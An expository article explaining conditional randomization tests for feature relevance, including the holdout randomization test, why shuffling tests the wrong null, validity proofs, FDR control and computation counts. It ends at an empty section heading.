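# Conditional randomization tests for feature relevance, and how a fixed model avoids refitting

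## The question and the original test

A conditional randomization test tests whether one feature, or input, in a dataset carries information about an outcome beyond what the other features carry. In a genetic study, for example, the features may be several hundred thousand DNA markers and the outcome a diagnosis. The test replaces one feature's values with artificial ones that relate to the other features just as the real values do, but have no link of their own to the outcome. It then checks whether a chosen measure of the feature's importance changes.

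Candès, Fan and colleagues introduced the test in *Panning for Gold* (2016; journal version 2018). Their test measures importance with a predictive model and has to refit that model for every set of artificial values. Later versions avoid most of this work, and one of them, the holdout randomization test, fits the model only once.

### The null hypothesis

Write Y for the outcome, X_j for the tested feature and X_-j for all the remaining features. The conditional independence null is

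H₀: Y ⫫ X_j | X_-j

where ⫫ stands for "is independent of" and the bar for "given". In words: for someone who already knows the remaining features, learning X_j changes nothing about the distribution of Y. In terms of probabilities, P(Y | X_j, X_-j) = P(Y | X_-j). A feature is irrelevant if the null holds for it, and relevant if it does not.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from hospital statistics. Hospitals that treat many severe cases have both more complications after surgery and more deaths, so the two rates are correlated, and it is plausible that the complications cause the deaths. But among hospitals whose patients are equally ill, the complication rate is not associated with the death rate. The complication rate predicts mortality only through severity of illness, so the null is true for it as long as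 severity is among the remaining features. If severity is removed from the dataset, the null becomes false, so relevance in this sense depends on which other features the analyst has recorded.

A simpler hypothesis is marginal independence, meaning that Y and X_j are unrelated if we ignore all other features. This hypothesis is false for the complication rate. A feature can also be marginally independent of Y and still be relevant. Candès and colleagues show this with an example equivalent to flipping two fair coins, where the outcome equals 1 when exactly one lands heads. Knowing either coin alone leaves the probability of a 1 at one half, so a marginal test cannot detect that coin's relevance. Both coins are relevant because together they determine the outcome.

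Which hypothesis to test depends on the decision. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) gives the example of a company with two new screening tests for a disease. If doctors will use only one test, the company should pick the one with the stronger marginal association. If doctors already use an established test and will add one more, the company should compare how much each candidate adds to the established one.

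In a linear or logistic regression of the correct form, the conditional independence null is equivalent to a zero coefficient for X_j, provided that no feature is an exact function of the others. If instead X_3 = X_1 − X_2, any two of the three features determine the third, so the null holds for all three even when the outcome depends on X_1 + X_2. The null also doesn't rule out a causal effect. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider a chain in which X changes M and M changes Y. Intervening on X would change Y, but X adds no information about Y once M has been measured.

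### What a model uses, and what a feature adds

Whether a fitted model uses a feature and whether that feature carries information in the population the data came from are separate questions, and neither answer implies the other. A model uses a feature if changing the feature's value, with the others held fixed, changes the prediction. A feature carries information in the population if the conditional independence null is false for it. People often conflate the two questions when they inspect a fitted model to find out which features matter.

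Raskutti and colleagues give an example with two identical columns, X_1 = X_2, and the prediction rule ½X_1 + ½X_2. Holding X_2 at 0 and moving X_1 from 0 to 2 moves the prediction from 0 to 1, so the rule uses X_1. But X_2 already determines X_1, so the null holds. The reverse can also happen. If the outcome is the square of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero, a linear model gives that feature a coefficient near zero and barely uses it, although the feature determines the outcome.

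Raskutti and colleagues also prove that the two notions coincide under certain conditions, mainly that the outcome is a noiseless function of the features and that the other features do not determine the value of the tested one. Most real datasets contain noise, so the result does not apply to them. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, Debeer and Strobl interpret the usual importance scores as describing only the fitted forest.

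*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) points out that a poor model may rely on an irrelevant feature, and that a faithful account of the model would then have to list that feature as important. A conditional randomization test also uses a fitted model, but only as a measuring instrument for testing a hypothesis about the population. A bad model makes the test less sensitive but does not make false alarms more frequent.

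### Error rates, p-values and loss

A type I error is rejecting the null for an irrelevant feature. Power is the probability of rejecting the null for a relevant feature. A test that never rejects makes no type I errors but has zero power, so judging a test requires both its type I error rate and its power.

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1, with smaller values indicating stronger evidence against the null. It is valid if, whenever the null is true, the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most α, for every α. Rejecting the null when the p-value is at or below 0.05 then gives a type I error rate of at most 5%. Standard formulas can give p-values that are far from valid. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 rows and 200 features, and the textbook p-value for an irrelevant feature was at or below 0.05 in about 17% of runs in one setting and 19% in another.

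With many features, the 5% rule can select too many irrelevant ones. If 600 features were irrelevant, it would select about thirty of them. Analysts therefore often control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, takes one p-value for each of m features and a target FDR q, say 10%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no greater than q·r/m, and selects the r features with the smallest p-values. With 600 features, a 10% target and ten selections, the cutoff is 0.1 × 10/600, or about 0.0017. The procedure keeps the FDR at or below q when the p-values are independent, and under some forms of dependence.

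A loss measures how wrong a prediction is on one row of data, such as by the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcome. A model can fit the noise in the rows it learned from, which makes its loss lower on those rows than on new data. So analysts commonly fit the model on training rows and set aside n' other rows. The holdout loss is the average loss of the fixed model on those n' rows.

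### Why shuffling a column tests the wrong null

A very common way to score a feature X_j is to fit a model, record its holdout loss, shuffle the values of X_j among the holdout rows, and record the loss again. This takes little compute, and a large rise in loss is supposed to show that the feature matters. Leo Breiman proposed a version of this method for random forests in 2001 under the name permutation importance.

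The method can fail with just two correlated features. Let X_1 and X_2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and let Y equal X_1 plus independent noise. X_2 is irrelevant because it adds no information about Y once X_1 is known. Suppose the fitted model predicts 0.7·X_1 + 0.3·X_2, as a method that spreads weight over near-duplicates might. Apart from the noise, its error is 0.3·(X_1 − X_2). The two features are usually close to each other, so the mean square of this error, which is the avoidable part of the loss, is only 0.09 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.018. Shuffling X_2 destroys the correlation and increases the avoidable loss tenfold, to 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, even though X_2 is irrelevant.

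The damage comes from rows that the shuffle makes unrealistic, such as one with X_1 = 2 and X_2 = −2. On the original rows, the model's misplaced weight on X_2 did little harm because X_2 was a good substitute for X_1.

A larger holdout set makes the problem worse. The expected gap stays at 0.162 while the random variation around it shrinks, so a test that compares the real loss with losses after shuffling becomes ever more certain to reject a true null. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) gives the general calculation for linear models. If the training set stays fixed, the terms that cause the gap do not vanish as the holdout set grows, although earlier work had argued that they do.

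Strobl and colleagues identified the hypothesis that shuffling does test. A shuffle leaves the joint distribution of the data intact only if

X_j ⫫ (Y, X_-j),

that is, if the feature is independent of the outcome and of all the remaining features as well. A rise in loss may reflect a violation of either part. Only the link to the outcome is of interest, and correlation among features is the normal state of real data. In their simulation, twelve features fed a linear outcome and four of the twelve correlated with one another at 0.9. Permutation importance greatly overrated the correlated features, including one whose true coefficient was zero. Strobl and colleagues then shuffled values only within groups of rows that resembled each other on the correlated features. The overrating shrank a good deal but did not disappear.

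Shuffling can be made to work for some statistics. In *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, Ai and Niu (2026) multiply two numbers for each row: a weight that depends on the tested feature and a residual, the part of the outcome that the remaining features fail to predict. They divide the sum of these products by an estimate of its standard deviation, separately for the real data and for each shuffle. Under their conditions, the real and shuffled statistics then approach the same standard normal distribution in large samples, even though shuffling breaks the links among features. The plain rise in loss lacks this structure, so the objection still applies to it.

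The alternative is to draw the artificial values differently. In the two-feature example, if the features are jointly normal, we can draw a new X_2 given X_1 = x from a normal distribution with mean 0.9·x and variance 0.19. The new values still have a correlation of 0.9 with X_1. The model's mean squared error stays at 0.018, and the irrelevant feature shows no importance on average.

### The original test, step by step

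The original conditional randomization test (original CRT) generalizes that last step. It needs the conditional distribution of X_j given X_-j. Candès and colleagues assume that the analyst knows this distribution and assume nothing about how Y depends on the features. Statisticians call this the model-X assumption. Regression usually does the reverse, modeling the outcome and assuming as little as possible about the features.

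A useful test of conditional independence has to assume something about the data. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that if a test controls type I error for every distribution satisfying the null, it rejects no more often than its permitted error rate under any alternative. Candès and colleagues argue that knowledge about the features is often easier to get than knowledge about how the outcome depends on them. In a genetic crossing experiment, the scientist controls the distribution of the features. Other fields may have many records that contain the features but not the outcome.

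As their example of a statistic, Candès and colleagues use a coefficient from the lasso. The lasso is a linear regression that chooses its coefficients b to minimize

½ · (sum of squared errors) + λ · (|b_1| + … + |b_m|).

The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. The size of the tested feature's coefficient, |b_j|, measures the feature's importance. The test then runs as follows.

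1. Fit the lasso to the real data and record T = |b_j|.
2. Make a resample, a copy of the data in which only the column X_j is new. For each row, draw the new value from the feature's conditional distribution, given that row's values of the remaining features and without looking at Y.
3. Fit the lasso to the resample and record the new size of the coefficient, T_1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K resamples and K values T_1, …, T_K.
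5. Compute the p-value

p = (1 + number of resamples with T_k ≥ T) / (K + 1).

If three of K = 99 resamples give a coefficient at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real data among the candidates. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/(K + 1), so a strict cutoff requires many resamples.

For the hospitals, step 2 would give each hospital a new complication rate, drawn from the rates typical of hospitals with patients as ill as its own. If complications matter only through severity, the real rates should look like another such draw, and the real coefficient should not stand out. The same reasoning gives a formal guarantee, which Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) restate in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*. Under the null, the probability that p ≤ α is at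 most α for every α. This holds at any sample size, with any number of features and for any statistic. The p-value is valid even if the lasso is quite wrong about the shape of the relationship.

Candès and colleagues had not seen this simple test proposed before. They name the propensity score as the most closely related method. It also uses the distribution of one variable given the others, but it requires that variable to be binary. When all features are independent of one another, drawing a feature from its conditional distribution is nearly the same as shuffling its values, so the test is nearly an ordinary permutation test. Ten years later, *CRT* (2026) states that the test controls type I error exactly "under idealized conditions" but faces significant practical hurdles.

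### Why this statistic forces a refit

One of those hurdles is computation, and it comes from using |b_j| as the statistic. The lasso fits all its coefficients jointly, so b_j depends on how the column X_j is related to the outcome and to every other column. Replacing X_j with a new column therefore means solving a new minimization problem.

The analyst cannot reuse the original fit for the resamples. The coefficient from that fit stays the same when the feature's column is replaced, so every resample would tie with the real data and the p-value would be (1 + K)/(K + 1) = 1 for any feature. A valid comparison applies the same function to the real data and to each resample, and here that function includes every step of the fitting, even any search for a good λ. The analyst therefore fits the model once on the real data and once on each resample, then repeats all of this for the next feature.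 Each fit would take far longer with a deep neural network than with the lasso.

Tansey and colleagues attribute the original test's heavy computation to this dependence on fitted parameters. The holdout version avoids refitting by using a statistic that measures only how well a fixed model predicts. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) also describes the original test as computationally prohibitive because of the refits.

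### The comparison with knockoffs

The test was a secondary contribution of *Panning for Gold*, which mainly proposed model-X knockoffs. Knockoffs are artificial features, one for each real feature, made without looking at the outcome. They are made so that swapping any set of real features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features, real and artificial, unchanged. The analyst fits one model to the real features and knockoffs together, then selects each real feature whose importance exceeds its knockoff's by a margin chosen to control the FDR.

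Knockoffs also rely on the model-X assumption, but they need only one fit for all the features. Candès and colleagues compared knockoffs with the original CRT on simulated data with 400 rows and 600 features. Neighboring features had a correlation of 0.3. The outcome followed a logistic regression in which 40 features had nonzero coefficients, and the target FDR was 10%. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the CRT p-values. They varied the size of the coefficients and ran 200 replications at each size.

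The original CRT had higher power than knockoffs and a similar FDR. But it took roughly three years of serial computing time, while knockoffs took about six hours, so the CRT was about 5,000 times slower.

Even the three-year figure depended on shortcuts. Choosing λ again each time by cross-validation, which tries several values on parts of the data, took too much computation, so Candès and colleagues fixed λ in advance by simulating from the true model, which is impossible with real data. They did the same for knockoffs to keep the comparison fair. Where the lasso gave the tested feature a coefficient of zero, they set the p-value to 1 without drawing any resamples. For the other features, they planned 10,000 resamples but stopped early once a small p-value became very unlikely.

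The size of the power advantage may not carry over to other data, because this is one simulated design with a linear signal and mild correlation. Knockoffs have a stronger guarantee of FDR control. The original CRT's p-values for different features can depend on one another arbitrarily, and Benjamini-Hochberg does not strictly control the FDR in that case, although it did so in effect here. One version of knockoffs does control it strictly, but the simulation used a slightly more liberal version that controls a modified form of the FDR.

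Candès and colleagues concluded that the original CRT was somewhat more powerful but "computationally infeasible for large data sets". They left it out of their larger simulations and their analysis of Crohn's disease, which began with 377,749 genetic markers. They left open how to speed up the test, but suggested sampling schemes that estimate small p-values from fewer resamples, and reusing earlier computations, since each resample changes only one column of the data. They also suggested looking for a statistic that is faster to compute than the lasso coefficient and at least as powerful.

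## The holdout version and why its p-values are valid

The holdout randomization test (HRT) avoids refitting by using one fixed model's loss on held-out data as its test statistic. Tansey and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2022. The HRT has the same guarantee as the original CRT, but the analyst must test the features on rows that were not used to train the model.

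### The procedure

1. Split the data into training rows and n' holdout rows.
2. Fit a model to the training rows. Any fitting method will do, including one that tries many settings and compares them by cross-validation within the training rows.
3. Compute t, the holdout loss on the real holdout rows.
4. Make a resample of the holdout rows, with new values of X_j drawn from the feature's conditional distribution.
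5. Run the same model on the resample and record its loss, t_1.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are K losses t_1, …, t_K.
7. Compute the p-value

p = (1 + number of resamples with t_k ≤ t) / (K + 1).

The inequality is the reverse of the one in the original test because here a low value of the statistic is evidence for relevance. A resample raises the p-value when the model predicts at least as well with the artificial values as with the real ones.

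To test another feature, the analyst returns to step 4 with the same model and the same t. The training rows never receive artificial values. The analyst only needs to be able to request predictions from the model, so the test works on a model that someone else built, as long as the holdout rows were not used to build it.

### Five rows by hand

Suppose a small trial records each patient's severity of illness z, treatment x and a later measurement y. A fair coin flip assigns each patient to treatment (x = 1) or no treatment (x = 0), independently of z, so the conditional distribution of the feature x given z is known exactly. The model fitted to the training rows is f = z + 2x, and five holdout rows remain.

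| Row | z | x | y | Prediction | Squared loss | Squared loss with x flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.04 | 4.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |

The squared losses on the real rows add up to 1.98, so the holdout loss is 1.98/5 = 0.396. Comparing totals gives the same p-value as comparing averages, and totals are easier to follow.

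A resample replaces the column x with five new coin flips. There are only 2⁵ = 32 possible columns, all equally likely, so we can list them instead of drawing at random. Flipping x in row 1, 2, 3 or 4 raises the total by 4.80, 2.80, 2.00 or 2.40, respectively. Flipping it in row 5 lowers the total by 0.80, which is less than any of those increases. So the only columns with a total no higher than the real column's are the real column and the one that differs from it in row 5 alone, which has a total of 1.18. The p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

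The list of 32 already includes the real column, so this calculation needs no added 1. With K = 99 random draws instead, each draw would have a 2/32 chance of reaching a total of 1.98 or less. Typically, about six draws would do so, giving p = (1 + 6)/100 = 0.07. Because five coin flips allow only 32 possible columns, the p-value from the full list would be 1/32, or about 0.03, even if the real column had the lowest total.

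A model that ignores x, such as f = z + 1, makes the same predictions for all 32 columns, so every column ties with the real one and p = 32/32 = 1. A model with the treatment effect backwards, f = z + 2 − 2x, has a total loss of 13.18 on the real rows. Only the column with row 5 flipped has a higher loss, 13.98, so p = 31/32. All three calculations use the same data. The test is unlikely to detect the effect if the model misses it or has it backwards.

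### Why the p-value is valid

D denotes the training rows, x the real holdout column of the tested feature, x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾ the resampled columns, Z the holdout values of the remaining features, and y the holdout outcomes. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. We assume that the rows are independent and the null is true.

1. Hold D, Z and y fixed. The fitted model depends only on D, so it is now a fixed function. The holdout loss is then a fixed rule L that turns any column for the tested feature into a number.

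2. Find the distribution of the real column given everything held fixed:

 P(x | D, Z, y) = P(x | Z, y) = P(x | Z).

 The first equality holds because the holdout rows are independent of the training rows. The second is the conditional independence null.

3. The test draws each resampled column from P(x | Z), independently of the real column and of the other resamples. So x, x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾ are K + 1 independent draws from a single distribution, and they are exchangeable.

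4. Apply L to every column. The same rule acts on each of them, so the K + 1 losses are exchangeable too.

5. Suppose no two losses are equal. The real loss is then equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The numerator of the p-value is its rank R, so P(R ≤ r) = r/(K + 1) for each whole number r up to K + 1. The event p ≤ α means R ≤ α(K + 1), and its probability is α(K + 1), rounded down to a whole number, divided by K + 1. That is at most α.

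6. If some losses are equal, call a loss "low" when at most r of the K + 1 losses, itself included, are less than or equal to it. There can be at most r low losses, because all of them are less than or equal to the largest low one. By exchangeability, the real loss is low with probability at most r/(K + 1), so the bound from step 5 still holds.

7. The bound holds for every possible D, Z and y, so it also holds on average over them. Hence P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

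Candès and colleagues proved the second equality in step 2, the central part of the argument, as a short lemma for the original test. In *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2019) state explicitly that the real dataset and all K resamples are exchangeable.

The proof holds regardless of the model's accuracy, the number of holdout rows or the number of features. It also holds for other losses, such as a classifier's error rate. Step 3 requires the true conditional distribution, and with an estimated one the columns are only approximately exchangeable.

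Liu and colleagues point out that the resamples can be dependent, as long as they are exchangeable with the real column. Berrett and colleagues use this freedom in their conditional permutation test, where each resample reorders the tested feature's observed values. The test gives higher probability to orderings that better fit the feature's conditional distribution, whereas a plain shuffle makes all orderings equally likely.

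### The added 1, and ties

Without the added 1, the p-value would be the share of resamples that do at least as well as the real data. For an irrelevant feature, the real loss is lower than all K resampled losses with probability 1/(K + 1). The p-value would then be zero, which would pass any cutoff.

The error matters most when there are many features. Suppose an analyst tests 600 irrelevant features with K = 999 resamples each, at a cutoff of 1 in 6,000. Valid p-values would produce at most 0.1 false selections on average. The plain share would produce 0.6, since each feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a share of zero. With the added 1, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,000, so the test cannot select any feature at this cutoff unless the analyst draws more resamples.

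Ties make the test conservative, meaning it rejects a true null less often than the cutoff allows. In the five-row example, flipping x in row 3 alone gives a total loss of 3.98, and so does flipping it in rows 2 and 5. These are the fifth and sixth lowest of the 32 totals, so both columns get the p-value 6/32 and no column gets 5/32. If the treatment had no effect, the chance of a p-value at or below 5/32 would be only 4/32.

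*Deploying the Conditional Randomization Test in High Multiplicity Problems* (Li and Candès, 2021) breaks ties at random instead, which makes the rank exactly uniform. For the model that ignores x, this would replace p = 1 with a random number from 1/32 to 1. The test would still be valid, but it would reject only by chance. Tansey and colleagues count ties against the feature and suggest that this hurts random forests in particular, because a small change in a feature's value often leaves a forest's prediction unchanged.

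### A model chosen by an adversary

Tansey and colleagues remark that an adversary could choose the model without raising the type I error rate. In step 1 of the proof, the adversary's choice becomes a fixed rule L. For an irrelevant feature, the real column and the resampled columns all have the same distribution given Z and y, so no fixed rule is more likely to give the lowest loss to the real column than to any particular resampled column.

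The adversary can still hide a relevant feature, as the backwards model did in the trial, but can't make irrelevant features look relevant at a rate above α. This holds even if the adversary builds a model that relies heavily on irrelevant features, because such a model predicts as badly on the resamples as on the real rows.

Shaer and Romano (2022), in *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests*, train a model with an objective that rewards both accuracy and getting worse when artificial values replace a feature's real ones. The analyst doesn't know which features are irrelevant, so the second reward applies to all of them. On the training rows, this can create a gap in loss between real and artificial values even for an irrelevant feature. On new rows, the expected gap for such a feature is zero whatever the fixed model, and the p-values stay valid.

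The p-values are also valid when the training rows depend on one another, contain errors in the outcomes, or come from a different population than the holdout rows. These problems can make the model worse, but the proof holds D fixed and never uses its distribution. Liu and colleagues cite a genetic application by Bates and colleagues, who learned a model from observational data and then used it to test features on data from a randomized experiment. The randomization supplied the features' conditional distributions.

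### Scoring a model on its own training rows

The guarantee fails if the analyst tests features on the rows that trained the model. The failure is most extreme for a model that memorizes its training rows, such as a one-nearest-neighbor model, which predicts the outcome of the most similar stored row. When it is tested on a training row, the most similar stored row is the row itself, so the model makes no errors.

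Suppose the model is trained and tested on the same five trial patients, and averages the outcomes when two stored rows are equally close. Its loss on the real column is zero. Flipping x in row 1 gives (z, x) = (1, 0), which is identical to stored row 4, so the model predicts 1.4 for a patient whose outcome was 3.2. Likewise, flipping x turns row 4 into row 1, row 2 into row 5, and row 5 into row 2. Row 3 becomes (2, 0), which is equally close to stored rows 3 and 4, so the model predicts the average of their outcomes. Every column other than the real one therefore has a positive loss, and p = 1/32, the smallest possible value.

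This calculation did not depend on the outcomes, except that they all differ. If we replaced them with five random numbers unrelated to the treatment, the p-value would still be 1/32, so a test at the 5% level would always reject. With continuous features and K random resamples, an irrelevant feature can likewise get the smallest possible p-value, 1/(K + 1).

The proof fails at step 2 if the training rows are also the test rows, because holding D fixed then also fixes the real column, while the resampled columns remain random. *Semi-knockoffs* states that, for any model, the losses on real and artificial values then no longer have the same distribution under the null, so the test is biased.

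The bias does not require memorization. Take the simplest regression possible, with an outcome that is pure noise and a single irrelevant feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a line through the origin, fitted by least squares to n rows. Let S be the sum, over the rows, of the feature times the outcome. The slope is then approximately S/n, and in large samples the total squared losses are approximately

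real column: (sum of y²) − S²/n

resampled column: (sum of y²) − 2·S·S̃/n + S²/n

where S̃ is the same sum as S but with the artificial values. The resample does at least as well as the real data when S·S̃ ≥ S². In other words, S̃ must have the same sign as S and be at least as far from zero. Given the outcomes, S and S̃ are draws from the same bell curve centered on zero, so the p-value is the area of a single tail beyond S. It is spread evenly between 0 and ½, and it falls at or below 0.05 in 10% of cases. A model with one coefficient is enough to double the type I error rate, because the fit has already adapted the sign of the slope to the real column.

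### Choosing the model after seeing the holdout rows

Looking at the holdout rows before choosing a model causes a similar bias. Suppose the analyst in the trial has two candidate models, f = z + 2x and the backwards f = z + 2 − 2x, and keeps the one with the lower holdout loss. The losses are 1.98 and 13.18, so the analyst keeps f = z + 2x and reports p = 2/32.

If the treatment had no effect, each of the 32 columns would have been equally likely. Two of them lead to f = z + 2x with a p-value of at most 2/32. Swapping the 0s and 1s in those two columns gives two others, which lead to the backwards model with equally small p-values. The real probability of a p-value at or below 2/32 is therefore 4/32, so choosing between only two models has doubled the error rate.

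The analyst can repair the test by repeating the choice of model on every resample, which makes the statistic the lower of the two models' losses. Four of the 32 columns have a value of 1.98 or less, so the p-value becomes 4/32 = 0.125, which is valid.

The model may depend on the outcomes y and the remaining features Z in the holdout rows, because the proof holds both fixed. Berrett and colleagues accordingly require only that the analyst choose the statistic without looking at the tested feature. Liu and colleagues' distilled CRT (dCRT) relies on this when it regresses Y on X_-j using all the rows. In the HRT, however, one model is usually used to test every feature, so each column is the tested one at some point. The safe rule is therefore to leave the holdout rows alone until the model is final. Choices that use only the training rows, including which features to test, are harmless.

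### Training and holdout rows that depend on each other

The first equality in step 2 also fails if the training rows carry information about the tested column in the holdout rows. Suppose a hospital dataset contains two visits by each patient, and a random split puts one in the training rows and the other in the holdout rows. A flexible model can learn to identify individual patients, so it predicts well on the real holdout rows, where a patient's blood pressure is close to its value at the other visit, and worse on resampled rows, where it may not be. Blood pressure can look relevant for this reason alone. If exact copies of a row fall on both sides of the split, the nearest-neighbor problem occurs again in full.

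Keeping all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split fixes this. Holdout rows from the same patient then depend on each other, so the analyst should draw that patient's artificial values jointly. Values drawn separately for each visit would vary more than the real values do, so the real and artificial columns would not be exchangeable.

Cross-validated versions use each part of the data in turn as the holdout rows. This proof does not cover them, because the rows that test one model also help to train the others.

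### Why refitting lets the original test use every row

The original CRT fits its model on the same rows that it uses for testing, but its p-values are valid because it refits the model to every resample. Fitting the model to the real column gives that column an unfair advantage in the test, and refitting gives each artificial column the same advantage.

In the proof, the fixed rule L now includes the fitting. No separate training rows are needed, because the real column isn't used before L is applied. Steps 3 to 7 hold unchanged.

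Refitting the model to each resample makes the test valid in both failed examples. A refitted nearest-neighbor model has zero loss on every resample, provided no two rows agree on every feature, so every resample ties with the real data and the p-value is 1. With this statistic, the test is valid but useless. In the one-feature regression, the loss on a refitted resample is approximately (sum of y²) − S̃²/n, so the resample does at least as well as the real data when S̃ is at least as far from zero as S in either direction. The p-value is now the area of both tails, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and the type I error rate returns to 5%.

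To keep its p-values valid, the original CRT fits the model K extra times per feature, and it tests on all the rows. The HRT needs no refits, but it fits its model on only the training rows and tests on only the holdout rows, which Tansey and colleagues put at 10–20% of the data in typical practice.

### Many features at once

One fitted model can test all m features. The proof applies to each feature separately, so each p-value is individually valid. The p-values still depend on one another, because all m tests use the same model and outcomes and compare their resamples with the same real loss t.

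The Bonferroni method, the simplest correction for many tests, selects only features with p-values at or below α/m. The chance of even one false selection is then at most α, however the p-values depend on each other, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. With m = 600 features and α = 5%, the cutoff is about 0.00008, and the analyst needs about 12,000 resamples per feature for any p-value to reach it.

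The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure usually selects more features, but its guarantees depend on how the p-values are related. Dobriban (2026) summarizes these guarantees in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*. If the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most the target q times the share of irrelevant features. The same bound holds under a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, learning that an irrelevant feature has a larger p-value never makes large p-values for other features less likely.

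Under arbitrary dependence, the guaranteed bound on the FDR grows by the factor 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 600 features this factor is about 7, so a target of 10% guarantees only that the FDR is at most about 70%. Dividing the target by the factor restores the 10% guarantee, but the analyst would then run the procedure at about 1.4% and find fewer relevant features.

There is no proof that HRT p-values are independent or have the required positive dependence. Liu and colleagues say that p-values from these tests technically lack the positive dependence, and *Semi-knockoffs* adds that analysts can rarely check such conditions. Tansey and colleagues nevertheless apply the ordinary procedure to HRT p-values, as do Shaer and Romano. The justification is that, in simulations, the procedure has kept the FDR near or below its target for all but artificial forms of dependence.

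This experience does not guarantee that the procedure controls the FDR, even in a much simpler setting. In 2026, Dobriban showed that control can fail for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, where statisticians had long believed it held whatever the correlations. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and one hidden variable pushes the nulls' statistics in one direction and those of the real signals in the other. At a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04% once there are enough hypotheses. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof, and Dobriban checked it.

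Few analysts would worry about an excess of 0.04 percentage points. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, reports a more general result by Lei for the same kind of tests. As the target α approaches zero, the worst-case FDR is at least about α·√log(1/α)/(2√π), so no fixed multiple of α can bound it. But this expression exceeds α only for targets below about 4 in a million. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, study data with a natural order, such as positions along a chromosome. They prove that if correlations between normal test statistics decay fast enough with distance, the FDR stays below the target times a factor that does not grow with the number of tests. Their condition allows quite slow decay.

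Sun's analysis suggests that the larger practical risk is that correlation can make the share of false selections in a single dataset much less predictable. The FDR is the average of that share over many hypothetical datasets, and it can stay almost unchanged. Sun simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them true nulls, at a target of 10%. The average share of false selections was close to 9% with or without correlation, but the standard deviation of that share rose from about 1 percentage point with independent tests to about 5 with a typical correlation of 0.1. An analyst with a single dataset may thus have a list with far more false selections than the target suggests, even though the procedure works as intended on average.

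These theorems and simulations concern normal test statistics, while HRT p-values are ranks of losses. A holdout loss averages over many rows and is often close to normal when n' is large, so the results are a reasonable guide for the HRT but not a guarantee.

Li and Candès propose a different selection method whose bounds allow for some dependence. The analyst ranks the features from most to least promising and picks a threshold c, such as 0.1. An irrelevant feature's p-value is above 0.1 about nine times as often as it is at or below 0.1, so the number of p-values above 0.1, divided by nine, estimates how many of those at or below 0.1 are false selections. The method goes as far down the list as this estimate permits and selects the features up to that point whose p-values are at or below 0.1. Nine resamples are enough for a p-value to reach that threshold.

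The order must not depend on the p-values. In the HRT, it can come from the training rows, for example by ranking features by the size of their coefficients in the model. With a fixed order and independent p-values, the method controls the FDR at q. If the p-values of irrelevant features are dependent but exchangeable, Li and Candès prove that the FDR is at most q + c(1 − q). This bound is 19% for q = c = 0.1, and they construct a case in which the FDR approaches the bound as the number of features grows.

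## What skipping refits saves, in operation counts and runtimes

The runtime of a randomization test depends on how often the analyst repeats three operations. A fit trains a model of the outcome. A scoring runs a fitted model on the holdout rows and averages the loss. The third operation, which is not always needed, estimates a conditional model, meaning the distribution of one feature given the others. Fits are usually the slowest of the three. Tansey and colleagues note that one fit can take hours or even days on a large dataset, while a scoring is much faster.

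### Counting the operations

With m features and K resamples per feature, the original CRT takes 1 + mK fits, since all the features can share the fit to the real data. The HRT takes one fit and 1 + mK scorings. Its cross-validated version takes one fit for each part of the data, and Tansey and colleagues used five parts in their benchmarks.

The dCRT regresses the outcome on the remaining features once per tested feature, so testing m features takes m fits. Each resample then needs only a small calculation, such as a regression on a single feature. Liu and colleagues show that if the model is a lasso, only features with nonzero coefficients need a new fit. Removing a feature whose coefficient is zero leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the analyst can reuse the fit on all features. If cross-validation chooses the penalty, the coefficient must also be zero in the fits that cross-validation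 used.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) refitting involves no resampling. It trains the model once with all the features and once without the tested feature, then compares the two models' losses on held-out rows. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, warn that retraining for every test may be infeasible for complex models or large datasets. LOCO needs no conditional model, but it lacks the exact guarantee that exchangeable resamples provide.

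| Method | Fits | Scorings | Conditional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRT | 1 + mK | none | m |
| HRT | 1 | 1 + mK | m |
| dCRT | m or fewer | none, but up to mK small calculations | m |
| LOCO | 1 + m | 1 + m | none |
| Knockoffs | 1, with 2m features | none | one joint model of all features |

The entries for the original CRT and knockoffs apply when the statistic is a coefficient. The last column applies when the analyst does not know the features' distribution.

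### An example with 500 features

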